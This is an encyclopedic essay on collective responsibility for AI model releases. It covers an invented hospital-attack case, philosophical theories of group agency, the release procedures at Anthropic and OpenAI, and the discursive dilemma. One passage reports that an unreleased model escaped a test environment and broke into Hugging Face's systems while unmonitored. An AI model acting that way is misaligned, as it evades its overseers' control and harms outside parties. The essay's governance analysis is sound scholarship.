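# Collective responsibility and safety decisions inside AI companies

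## What responsibility means, and whose responsibility is in question

Collective responsibility is the responsibility of groups, such as companies, committees and nations, for what they do or fail to do. Philosophers disagree about whether it is anything more than the responsibility of the people in the group. The dispute matters for companies that develop the most capable AI models because many people usually take part in the decision to release a model to the public or to customers.

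In an invented case, five testers at an AI company study a new model and report that in four of sixty trials it produced a working method for breaking into hospital computer systems. A safety group of seven people reads the report and recommends release, provided that a filter blocks such requests. An executive accepts the recommendation and approves the release. A committee of the company's board receives a one-page summary before the launch. It can object, but nobody asks it to vote, and it stays silent. Two months later, a criminal gang gets around the filter and uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and patients die. A rival company had a comparable model on the market the whole time. Everyone inside the company did roughly what their job required, and each relied on someone else's work.

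### Five senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the deaths has several correct answers because "responsible" has several senses. Most modern lists of these senses derive from one by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI systems and separates causal responsibility, responsibility that comes with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Decisions inside a company require a fifth sense, accountability.

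Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. A person bears it by being a cause of the outcome, and an outcome can have many causes. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The executive's approval, the model's abilities, the weak filter and the gang's intentions were together enough to produce the attack. Without the approval, the other conditions would not have been enough, so the approval was a cause. This holds even if the gang would otherwise have used the rival's model, a case in which the simpler test of whether the deaths would have happened anyway gives the wrong answer. The gang's act was also a cause, and so was the safety group's advice if the executive would not have gone against it. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for moral responsibility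 and for legal liability, but not sufficient for either. They also mention that NHS England advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people hear blame in it.

A duty is something an agent ought to do, so it is forward-looking. Many duties come with a role, and Porter and colleagues propose that a well-designed role has a clear description, suits its context, is achievable, and does not conflict with the holder's other duties. For instance, an engineer under orders to deliver on time should not have to choose between meeting the deadline and making the product acceptably safe. In the invented release, the testers' duty is clear enough, but it is unclear whether the board committee, which only receives information, must also look for problems. Nobody has the job of checking whether the filter withstands a determined attacker. The testers finished before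 the filter existed, the safety group made the filter a condition, and the executive treated the condition as met.

Blameworthiness concerns past conduct. Porter and colleagues hold that people deserve blame for an outcome if they caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of a general standard of care. If a member of the safety group had known that no one had tried to break the filter, and had left this out of the recommendation to protect the launch date, that person would deserve a good deal of blame, quite possibly more than the executive who gave the final approval. In the case as it stands, no one seems to deserve much blame, though the people involved may deserve more than they would like to think. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that executives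 cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake. The excuse fails if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast.

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence, whether or not one deserves blame. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving blame. If the board can question and dismiss the executive, she is accountable for the release even when the safety group was at fault. In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), the British philosopher H. D. Lewis discussed a Prime Minister who says he is ready to take the blame for his Chief of Staff. Lewis admired the gesture but thought it changed nothing morally, because the Prime Minister cannot become guilty of a colleague's error even if he loses office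 over it.

Legal liability, finally, is exposure to punishment or an order to pay compensation, and it can move from one party to another. Feinberg, in *Коллективная ответственность* (2025), the Russian translation of a paper he gave in 1968, points to employers who must compensate the victims of an employee's negligence even when the employee disobeyed orders and the employer had hired and supervised with care. The employer can better afford to pay, and the rule encourages care in assigning dangerous work. Guilt does not transfer in this way. Hannah Arendt, replying to Feinberg in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), endorsed his formula that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". So a court could order the AI company to pay the patients' families without finding that anyone there deserved blame. One person can also be held liable while the firm is not. After an Uber test car killed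 Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, but stress that the engineering failures were well documented and that prosecutors did not charge the company.

### A crowd, an industry and a company

Some groups resemble an agent more than others. At one end are strangers who happen to be in the same place. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that passengers in a subway car who watch a beating and do nothing can bear responsibility together. She held such a collection "morally responsible for failing to transform itself into an organized group" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, 2005). She thought the responsibility then falls on every member, perhaps in very different proportions.

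That last step is doubtful. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, imagines a passenger who calls the police and appeals to the others for help, but they look away. The passengers as a collection still failed to act, yet this one did nothing wrong, so she has no share of the blame. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, raises a related worry with the case of a man trapped under a girder that any two people could lift. In a purely causal sense, every pair of people who failed to lift it is equally involved in his death. Since sanctions against a group always fall on its members, Petersson wants a way to distinguish those who knowingly stood by from everyone else.

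AI companies follow one another's releases and could agree on common tests, but they have no procedure for making decisions as a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Larry May's category of the "putative group", which seems to fit them. Such a group lacks a decision procedure but has enough leadership and solidarity to set one up, and May holds that its members share responsibility if they fail to organise against a harm. It is unclear whether rival firms have the solidarity he had in mind. On his view, blaming "the industry" for a race to release means blaming each company for its part in not organising.

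A single company is an organised group. According to the philosopher Peter French, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, such a group has a chart of positions and rules for recognising which decisions are the organisation's rather than an individual's. Under such rules, the executive's approval of the model counts as the company's decision, while an opinion she gives over dinner does not. An organised group also survives changes of membership. In Feinberg's example, a philosophy department agrees to admit a student to the dissertation stage after two members volunteer to supervise. A year later one has left, the other has died, and nobody else will read the work. The department breaks its promise, though no remaining member feels personally bound by it. The safety group and the board committee may also be organised groups within the company, so more than one group can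 be a candidate for blame over the same release.

Feinberg also distinguished two ways in which a group can be at fault. When some people rob a bank, others lend them guns, someone drives and a friendly farmer hides the robbers, the group's fault is just the sum of what each of them did. But he thought a group could also be at fault when no member was. Suppose a lone gunman robs a trainload of passengers who could have overpowered him together, with one or two of them injured. Nobody can fairly demand that any particular passenger be a hero, but Feinberg held that there was still a fault in how the group was organised, or in its lack of organisation. The invented release could fit either description. If each person cut a corner, the company's fault may be only the sum of theirs, but if each did a reasonable job and the filter still went untested, the case looks more like the train robbery.

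### Individualism and collectivism

Individualists hold that only persons can bear moral responsibility. Lewis stated this view most uncompromisingly, calling collective responsibility a "barbarous notion". He argued that deserving blame depends on one's own choice between right and wrong, that no one becomes morally worse because of what someone else chooses, and that "society" or a "structure" is an abstraction that makes no choices. So when several people commit a burglary together, "It is not one crime that we have but many", and each person's guilt is in proportion to that person's part. Lewis accepted that a teacher may sometimes have to punish a whole class and that the law may proceed against a corporation as a single entity, but he regarded these as practical devices that have no bearing on guilt.

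Lewis also assumed that people are guilty only over conduct they themselves considered wrong, which is much harder to accept. In the hypothetical release, nobody thought they were doing wrong, so on his view nobody is guilty, however careless the work. An individualist can, and probably should, drop this premise and count negligence as a ground for blame. That puts some responsibility back on the staff without making the company a moral agent.

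Collectivists hold that some groups bear responsibility in their own right. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that a group can be responsible for an outcome even if, in the limiting case, none of its members is. He restricts this claim to organised groups that qualify as moral agents. Pedestrians who happen to converge in a freak stampede are not such a group, so if none of them was careless, nobody is responsible for the injuries. Cooper (1968), in *Collective Responsibility*, had earlier defended collectivism with an argument from language. He argued that many statements about groups are not equivalent to statements about particular people, because a group can persist while its membership changes. He allowed that some statements are just about individuals, as when a schoolmaster says the Third Form gave him grey hair and means Johnny, Mike and Charlie. Downie, in a reply also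 called *Collective Responsibility*, agreed that statements about a collective's acts can't be translated into statements about particular people, but denied that the responsibility left over is moral. In his view, moral responsibility requires a faulty moral choice, and only individuals make those. Downie seems right about what the linguistic argument can prove. A collectivist still has to show that a company makes moral choices, and that depends on what it takes for a group to be an agent.

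A responsibility shortfall occurs when the blame that individuals deserve adds up to less than the harm seems to warrant. List, though a collectivist himself, argues that a shortfall does not show that the company bears the rest. Shortfalls may be possible if individualism is true, and they may be undesirable, but individualism could still be true because morality may just have this unwelcome feature. He credits Hein Duijf with a more careful diagnosis, in which anyone who finds a shortfall intolerable has to revise something. They could deny that there is one, adopt stricter standards for individuals, or accept that groups can bear responsibility.

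### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome when many people contributed to it is known as the problem of many hands. The name comes from Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which argues that so many officials contribute to a modern state's policies, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for a policy to any of them. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, which are to hold whoever is at the top of the hierarchy responsible or to spread responsibility over the whole collective. He instead defended personal responsibility and examined the excuses that officials offer.

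In his 2017 essay, Thompson rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. The executive might say this about the rival's model. Thompson argues that if the excuse worked for one person, it would work for everyone else who was ready to do the same thing, and none of them would be responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Two or three people in the company may well be responsible for launching with a filter that no one had tried to break, even if nobody is responsible for "the hospital deaths" as such.

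Thompson concedes that the damage done by a large organisation often exceeds the total blame that can fairly be assigned to individuals. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, contrast Thompson's problem of many hands with the philosopher Philip Pettit's "problem of no hands", in which a collective agent is morally responsible but none of its members is. They think both conclusions are too quick. In practice, a company with the problem of many hands needs a better investigation or clearer roles, but if the problem is one of no hands, even a perfect investigation would find no individual to blame.

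Neither problem is the "responsibility gap" familiar from AI ethics, which concerns the acts of autonomous machines. A system that learns its behaviour and acts without direct supervision may do things that its makers neither controlled nor could foresee, and Porter and colleagues note that the usual conditions for holding humans responsible are then harder to meet. That difficulty could arise for a programmer working entirely alone. Many hands, for its part, could arise over a drug or a bridge. The two can occur together, since a model's unpredictability affects what the safety group could have foreseen, but the decision to release was a human one from beginning to end. (Writers on groups confuse matters by using "responsibility gap" in senses of their own. List means a shortfall of blame, and in formal work the phrase covers outcomes that no single person had a strategy to prevent.)

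An individualist and a collectivist could agree on every fact about the invented release and still disagree about whether the company itself, rather than its people, should have had someone try to break the filter before launch. Even if they settled that disagreement, they could find that no one inside the company has to answer for the omission. The release of a dangerous model therefore raises two questions. Can the company owe something that no member of its staff owes? Do release committees and staged approvals leave anyone accountable for the risk?

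## Who decides on a model's release at the main AI companies

In the invented release, testers reported, a safety group recommended, an executive approved and a board committee read a summary. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that assign roles of this kind. In Peter French's view of organisations, such rules determine whose approval counts as the company's decision. At both companies, the chief executive makes the final decision on a release, alone or with one other officer, and the board does not ordinarily vote. The companies differ more on who must agree to a release that is justified by comparison with rivals, and on who can change the rules.

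### Anthropic

Anthropic's current rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy is voluntary and concerns catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and some that only its staff use. It must set out the evidence about what the models can do, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

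Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report on them. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the internal feedback go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any plans for development or release that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects most of the board.

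Nobody at Anthropic has the formal task of recommending for or against a release. The drafters come close, since they have to argue in their report that the benefits justify the risks, but the policy doesn't require any group to take a position before the two officers do. It also has no rule for what happens if the officers disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, so either can block a release. The second officer's veto would be weaker if the chief executive could dismiss that officer than if only the board could, and the policy doesn't specify who can.

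Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports. Its policy requires a new public analysis at release only if the company judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. In either case, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" release decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. For a much riskier model in internal deployment, Anthropic must publish an analysis within thirty days of recognising the risk, and the next Risk Report must review how the company made the decision. Staff may therefore have used such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company can read the reasoning.

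Outside reviewers comment on reports but cannot block any decision. Anthropic must commission a review only when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. It gained both powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within thirty days. Ordinarily, the two officers have already made their decision by then. Anthropic writes that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

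### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more explicit advisory stage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area, it defines a High level of capability, at which a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical level, at which it opens a new route. Before a release, staff test the model and record the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches either level, a Safeguards Report has to describe the protections and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI does not specify which team writes either report.

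Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk.

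The group's position is weak. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who settles the group's view when a final decision is needed. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster" a release. However, the group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model. If it wrongly decides that the framework does not apply, the model can bypass the whole procedure.

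The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has "visibility" into the process. It can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But a release does not need the committee's approval, and OpenAI sets no deadline for informing the committee before launch. Similarly, the board committee in the invented case could object but did not have to vote.

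A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its section on the allocation of responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the relevant risks for EU purposes. The section names no individual or office below the level of a board. Elsewhere the document states that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for continued development, but it does not say who approves it. The decision rules of 2025, to which the framework refers, provide that information.

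The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds of harm. The earlier one counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold in the legal document is more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The hypothetical hospital attack might well fall below both. The advisory group would still have reviewed the model, because OpenAI applies the 2025 procedure to every frontier model it plans to release. But the group assesses the risk of much larger disasters, so an attack on one hospital could be foreseeable and still fall outside its assessment.

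The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's 2025 framework. "Unstated" means the company's document has no rule on the point, although company law or an unpublished rule may settle it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers the evidence | Internal experts; other staff and usually outsiders comment | Staff who test the model and write the two reports; which team is unstated |
| Recommends | No separate body | Safety Advisory Group |
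| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Must also approve | Board and trust, if a comparison with rivals plays a major role | Nobody |
| Can overrule the decision | Unstated | Board |
| Hears about the decision | Board and trust, after approval; at least 200 employees see the full report | Board committee, at no stated time; employees can request a summary |
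| Appoints the other officer or the advisers | Unstated | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Changes the rules | Board, after consulting the trust, on a proposal from the two officers | Chief executive or a designated person, after the advisory group's recommendation |

As the last row shows, the person who decides on releases at OpenAI can also approve changes to the procedure for deciding, subject to the board's power to step in. At Anthropic, the two officers can propose a change, but the board has to approve it. At least on paper, a chief executive could therefore change the rules more easily at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

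### When a rival's model is part of the argument

The invented company had a rival with a comparable model already on the market. An executive in that position may base her argument on marginal risk, which is the risk her company's model adds to the existing risk from other companies' models. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the added risk may be small even when the total risk is large.

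If this argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the company also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, the report must compare its models and protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe what the company did to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds only a limited amount to the overall risk. These rules became more important in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained that commitment.

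If this rule had applied in the invented case, the silent committee might have had to vote. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a "major" role. It would probably be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and is one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final. The officer could honestly conclude that the comparison with rivals was only a supporting consideration, and the board and the trust would then hear about the decision afterwards. The required approval is also for a Risk Report, and the policy does not explain how it works when the company releases a model between reports.

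OpenAI takes rivals into account in two ways. Its advisory group may consider the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The company may also lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit when OpenAI can use a rival's release to justify weaker safeguards, and the last is stricter than anything in Anthropic's procedure for such cases. But the chief executive or a designated person still makes the decision and does not need the board's approval.

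Thompson rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. Neither company rules out comparisons with rivals, though, and there may be good reasons not to, since they can be relevant to how much harm a release will do. Anthropic's requirement at least means that when a decision relies heavily on such a comparison, more people have to put their names to it.

### The procedures in use

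OpenAI's procedure had its most serious test in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before, from test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. On 18 August, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI later released Astra with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* for the launch.

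Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The rules added no approver for such models, so the same advisory group would make a recommendation and the same chief executive or designated person would decide when the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it announced the rewrite only after concluding that Astra might have become Critical.

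The episode counts in the procedure's favour because OpenAI found a dangerous capability before release, told the public and slowed down. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

In the other, less encouraging event behind the rewrite, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. There was no release for anyone to approve. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model, and that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's framework covers important agents in internal deployment and Critical models during development,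 but those rules help only if someone first recognises how capable the model is. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% extra computing.

Anthropic's most visible recent decision was to hold models back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Amodei had announced in an essay that he had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The policy lets the company do this whenever it thinks fit, as Anthropic made explicit in April. The company can start such a pause without approval from the board or the trust. It can also end one without their approval, unless marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

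Anthropic has also involved more people in gathering evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to the company much like that of employees. They could find problems that a reviewer reading a finished report would miss. But the July policy predates them, and its procedure gives them no vote.

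### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess whether its models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the team had not been disbanded, and that leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes this denial above an earlier article based on the Financial Times report, and the outlet admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

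Both sides accept that senior people now handle different kinds of risk separately, but they disagree over whether a single team still oversees them. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

Critics of the change can point out that some risks span more than one subject and that, if the Financial Times is right, no team would have an overview of them all. A separate team is also easier to question after something goes wrong. The Next Web added that OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety groups, and quoted Jan Leike, who led one of them before resigning in 2024, as saying that the company was neglecting safety in favour of products. However, a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner and have a better chance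 of getting it fixed. OpenAI also slowed Astra after the reorganisation, so the change evidently did not prevent it from acting on a warning. This is weak evidence for the company's side, because it is a single decision made in the weeks after a public embarrassment.

The same article describes the old team as owning the decision about whether a model had reached a critical threshold, but under the written procedure the Safety Advisory Group made that judgment, and the chief executive or a designated person decided what to do about it. The reorganisation therefore affected the people who gather and interpret the evidence, but did not change who had the formal power to decide. This could still matter a great deal, because the advisory group can only assess evidence that reaches it. Jain's role is useful to know for the same reason. OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom the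 risk specialists reported, and if a warning fails to reach the advisory group, she is an obvious person to ask. But OpenAI had not said who made the August decision to slow Astra, so outsiders could not tell whether the advisers had pressed for it or the chief executive had acted first.

### Who can remove the deciders

A board can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive, so it matters who chooses Anthropic's directors. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders have almost no control.

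If the trustees lost confidence in the release decisions of Amodei, one of the co-founders, they could elect directors willing to dismiss him, and investors who wanted faster releases could not outvote them. This protects the board from some commercial pressure, but it makes the character and independence of a few trustees very important. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. The founders' voting control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for ninety days. Until then, they can give away most of their shares, as they have pledged to do, without losing that control.

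OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but could not sustain the decision. It reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Members of the Safety Advisory Group are much easier to replace. They serve one-year terms, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, decides whether to reappoint them. Advisers who regularly recommend against releases therefore need reappointment from the person whose plans their advice would delay.

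## Whether a company is an agent distinct from its staff

When OpenAI's chief executive approves a model, people say that OpenAI released it. Collectivists take this literally. They hold that a company can be a group agent, meaning an organised group that forms judgments and goals and acts on them, and that this agent is distinct from its members. If they are wrong, "OpenAI released it" is just a convenient way to talk about Sam Altman and his colleagues, and the company cannot have duties of its own because there is no separate agent to have them.

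### Conditions for agency

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List uses one definition of an agent for people, animals, machines and groups, because a special definition for groups would leave unclear what they have in common with other agents. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It can also act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs. List's example is believing there is tea in the kitchen, wanting some and going to get it. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off. A company needs much more than this kind of agency to deserve blame.

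The company in the invented hospital case seems to meet the conditions easily. It believed its filter was adequate, wanted to sell the model, and launched it. But the representation condition is harder to establish, because the executive's belief that the filter works is in her head, and it isn't obvious why it should also count as the company's belief.

Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can act for its own reasons because it has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of positions and rules for recognizing a decision as the corporation's. Some of the rules are procedural, such as a requirement that a decision made at one level be ratified at a higher one, sometimes at the very top. Others require that the decision fit the corporation's basic policies. On his account, if a decision satisfies both kinds of rule, the corporation has acted for a corporate reason,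 whatever private reasons its people had. A vice-president might back a launch to secure a bonus, while the company's reason for launching is that it judged the remaining danger acceptable after a risk assessment.

### Which judgments belong to an AI company

On French's account, an Anthropic Risk Report begins as the opinion of the experts who draft it and becomes the company's judgment when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accept it. Criticisms in other employees' feedback remain those employees' own. List argues that such disagreement does not count against a group's agency if an observer still has to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

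A threshold determination is a clearer case of a company's belief because many other decisions depend on it. For instance, OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was Critical affected which protections the model needed before release. A policy is closer to a goal or commitment. When Anthropic dropped its promise not to train potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, the company's commitments changed, even if no employee's convictions did.

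These documents are not conclusive if the company's conduct does not fit them. *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, by the philosopher Stephanie Collins, requires an organisation to pass two tests for agency. The functionalist test concerns its internal workings. The belief that there is ice cream in the freezer leads a person who wants ice cream to go there, and an organisation's belief must likewise be connected to its other attitudes and its behaviour. The interpretivist test is whether an observer can explain and predict the organisation's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Since OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, an observer could reasonably say that the company believed the model did not need monitoring, whether or not anyone had written that down.

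Critics of French have objected that companies often don't make decisions through the official structure he describes. The objection is fair against any account that relies only on the organization chart. Collins answers it by counting culture as part of the decision procedure. In her example, a committee's formal rule is equal discussion, but by custom the older men speak first and for longer. At an AI company, an unwritten expectation that nobody delays a launch over a doubtful test result would also be part of the procedure, and could matter more than the written rules.

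### Three reviewers and a release that none of them supports

So far, every judgment of the company has also been the judgment of somebody in it. The most famous argument for group agency describes a case in which a group reaches a judgment that none of its members holds. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed a puzzle in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that it can arise in any group that makes connected judgments. One of the paper's examples is a firm whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution.

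Suppose an AI company asks three reviewers to judge whether the tests of a new model were thorough, whether the safeguards hold, and whether security is good enough to prevent theft of the model. They all agree that the company should release the model if and only if all three conditions are met. Their judgments are as follows.

| | Tests were thorough | Safeguards hold | Security suffices | Release |
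|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on each condition for release and draws its conclusion from the results, every condition passes by 2 to 1 and the model is released, although all three reviewers oppose release. If it votes only on release, the reviewers unanimously reject it. If it votes on everything, it accepts all the conditions, accepts that they are sufficient, and refuses to release the model. The company then contradicts itself, even though each reviewer is consistent. In this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, a group can follow its members' views on each question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes go against its members' views.

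Both consistent options have a drawback. A company that votes only on release makes the cautious decision not to release, but it would struggle to publish an explanation, because for each condition, most reviewers think it was met. If the company votes on the conditions instead, it can publish a complete chain of reasoning, but for a launch that everyone it consulted considers a mistake.

The second option is probably worse for safety. Suppose that each condition is initially as likely to be true as false, that each reviewer answers each question correctly 80% of the time, and that the conditions and the reviewers' errors are all independent. If the reviewers vote 2 to 1 that each condition holds, each is 80% likely to hold, but the chance that all three hold is only about 51%. Yes-or-no votes don't show this. List and Pettit deliberately study only outright judgments, not degrees of confidence,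 so their dilemma is partly a warning against reducing a risk assessment to a checklist.

### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules cannot. In their theorem, at least two people judge a set of connected propositions that includes some P and Q, the combined claim "P and Q", and the denial of that claim. Everyone's judgments are complete, which means that they accept each proposition or its denial. They are also consistent, so nobody accepts both, and deductively closed, so everyone accepts whatever follows from what they already accept. A rule turns these individual judgments into judgments of the group. The theorem places three conditions on it:

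- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people swap judgments with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets these conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

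In the proof, P is "the tests were thorough" and Q is "the safeguards hold". One reviewer accepts both, another accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. Two people accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because "P and Q" follows from the first two. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a claim it has rejected. For a larger odd number of people, List and Pettit add pairs of people with opposite opinions, which keeps the three counts equal. In an even-numbered group, the members can split equally over "P and Q", and a rule that considers only the number of supporters must then accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

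The result therefore covers far more than majority voting. Rules that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity fail too. A group that wants consistent judgments has to give something up, and List and Pettit examine the options.

The company could give up completeness by taking no position on some questions. With four propositions to decide, as in the table, a threshold of more than three quarters guarantees that the group never accepts both a proposition and its denial. With three reviewers, all three must agree. The company would then endorse only the refusal to release, and would have no official view about whether the tests, the safeguards or the security had fallen short. This is a sensible way to run a safety review, but it doesn't help the engineers who have to fix the problem.

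The company could also give up universal domain and hope that discussion brings the reviewers closer together. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of people can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle then always agrees with the majority, so the group is as consistent as that person. The reviewers in the table cannot line up this way, because whoever stands in the middle is the only one to reject some condition. Voting on the conditions and deriving the conclusion gives up systematicity, since the group treats some questions as prior to others, and people may disagree about which should come first. Finally, the company could give up anonymity and let one person's judgments decide.

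### From the theorem to a mind of the group's own

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with avowed purposes will face the discursive dilemma and is bound to resolve it "by imposing the discipline of reason at the collective" level. He concludes that such groups are intentional subjects, and even persons of an institutional kind. Put together with the theorem, his argument runs roughly as follows:

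1. A group that pursues a purpose makes judgments over time that bear on one another, and it cannot pursue the purpose well if they conflict.
2. No rule that meets the theorem's conditions will keep the group's judgments complete and consistent whatever its members think.
3. The group must therefore be ready to adopt judgments that most of its members, or even all of them, reject.
4. A group that does this has judgments of its own and is, to that extent, autonomous.

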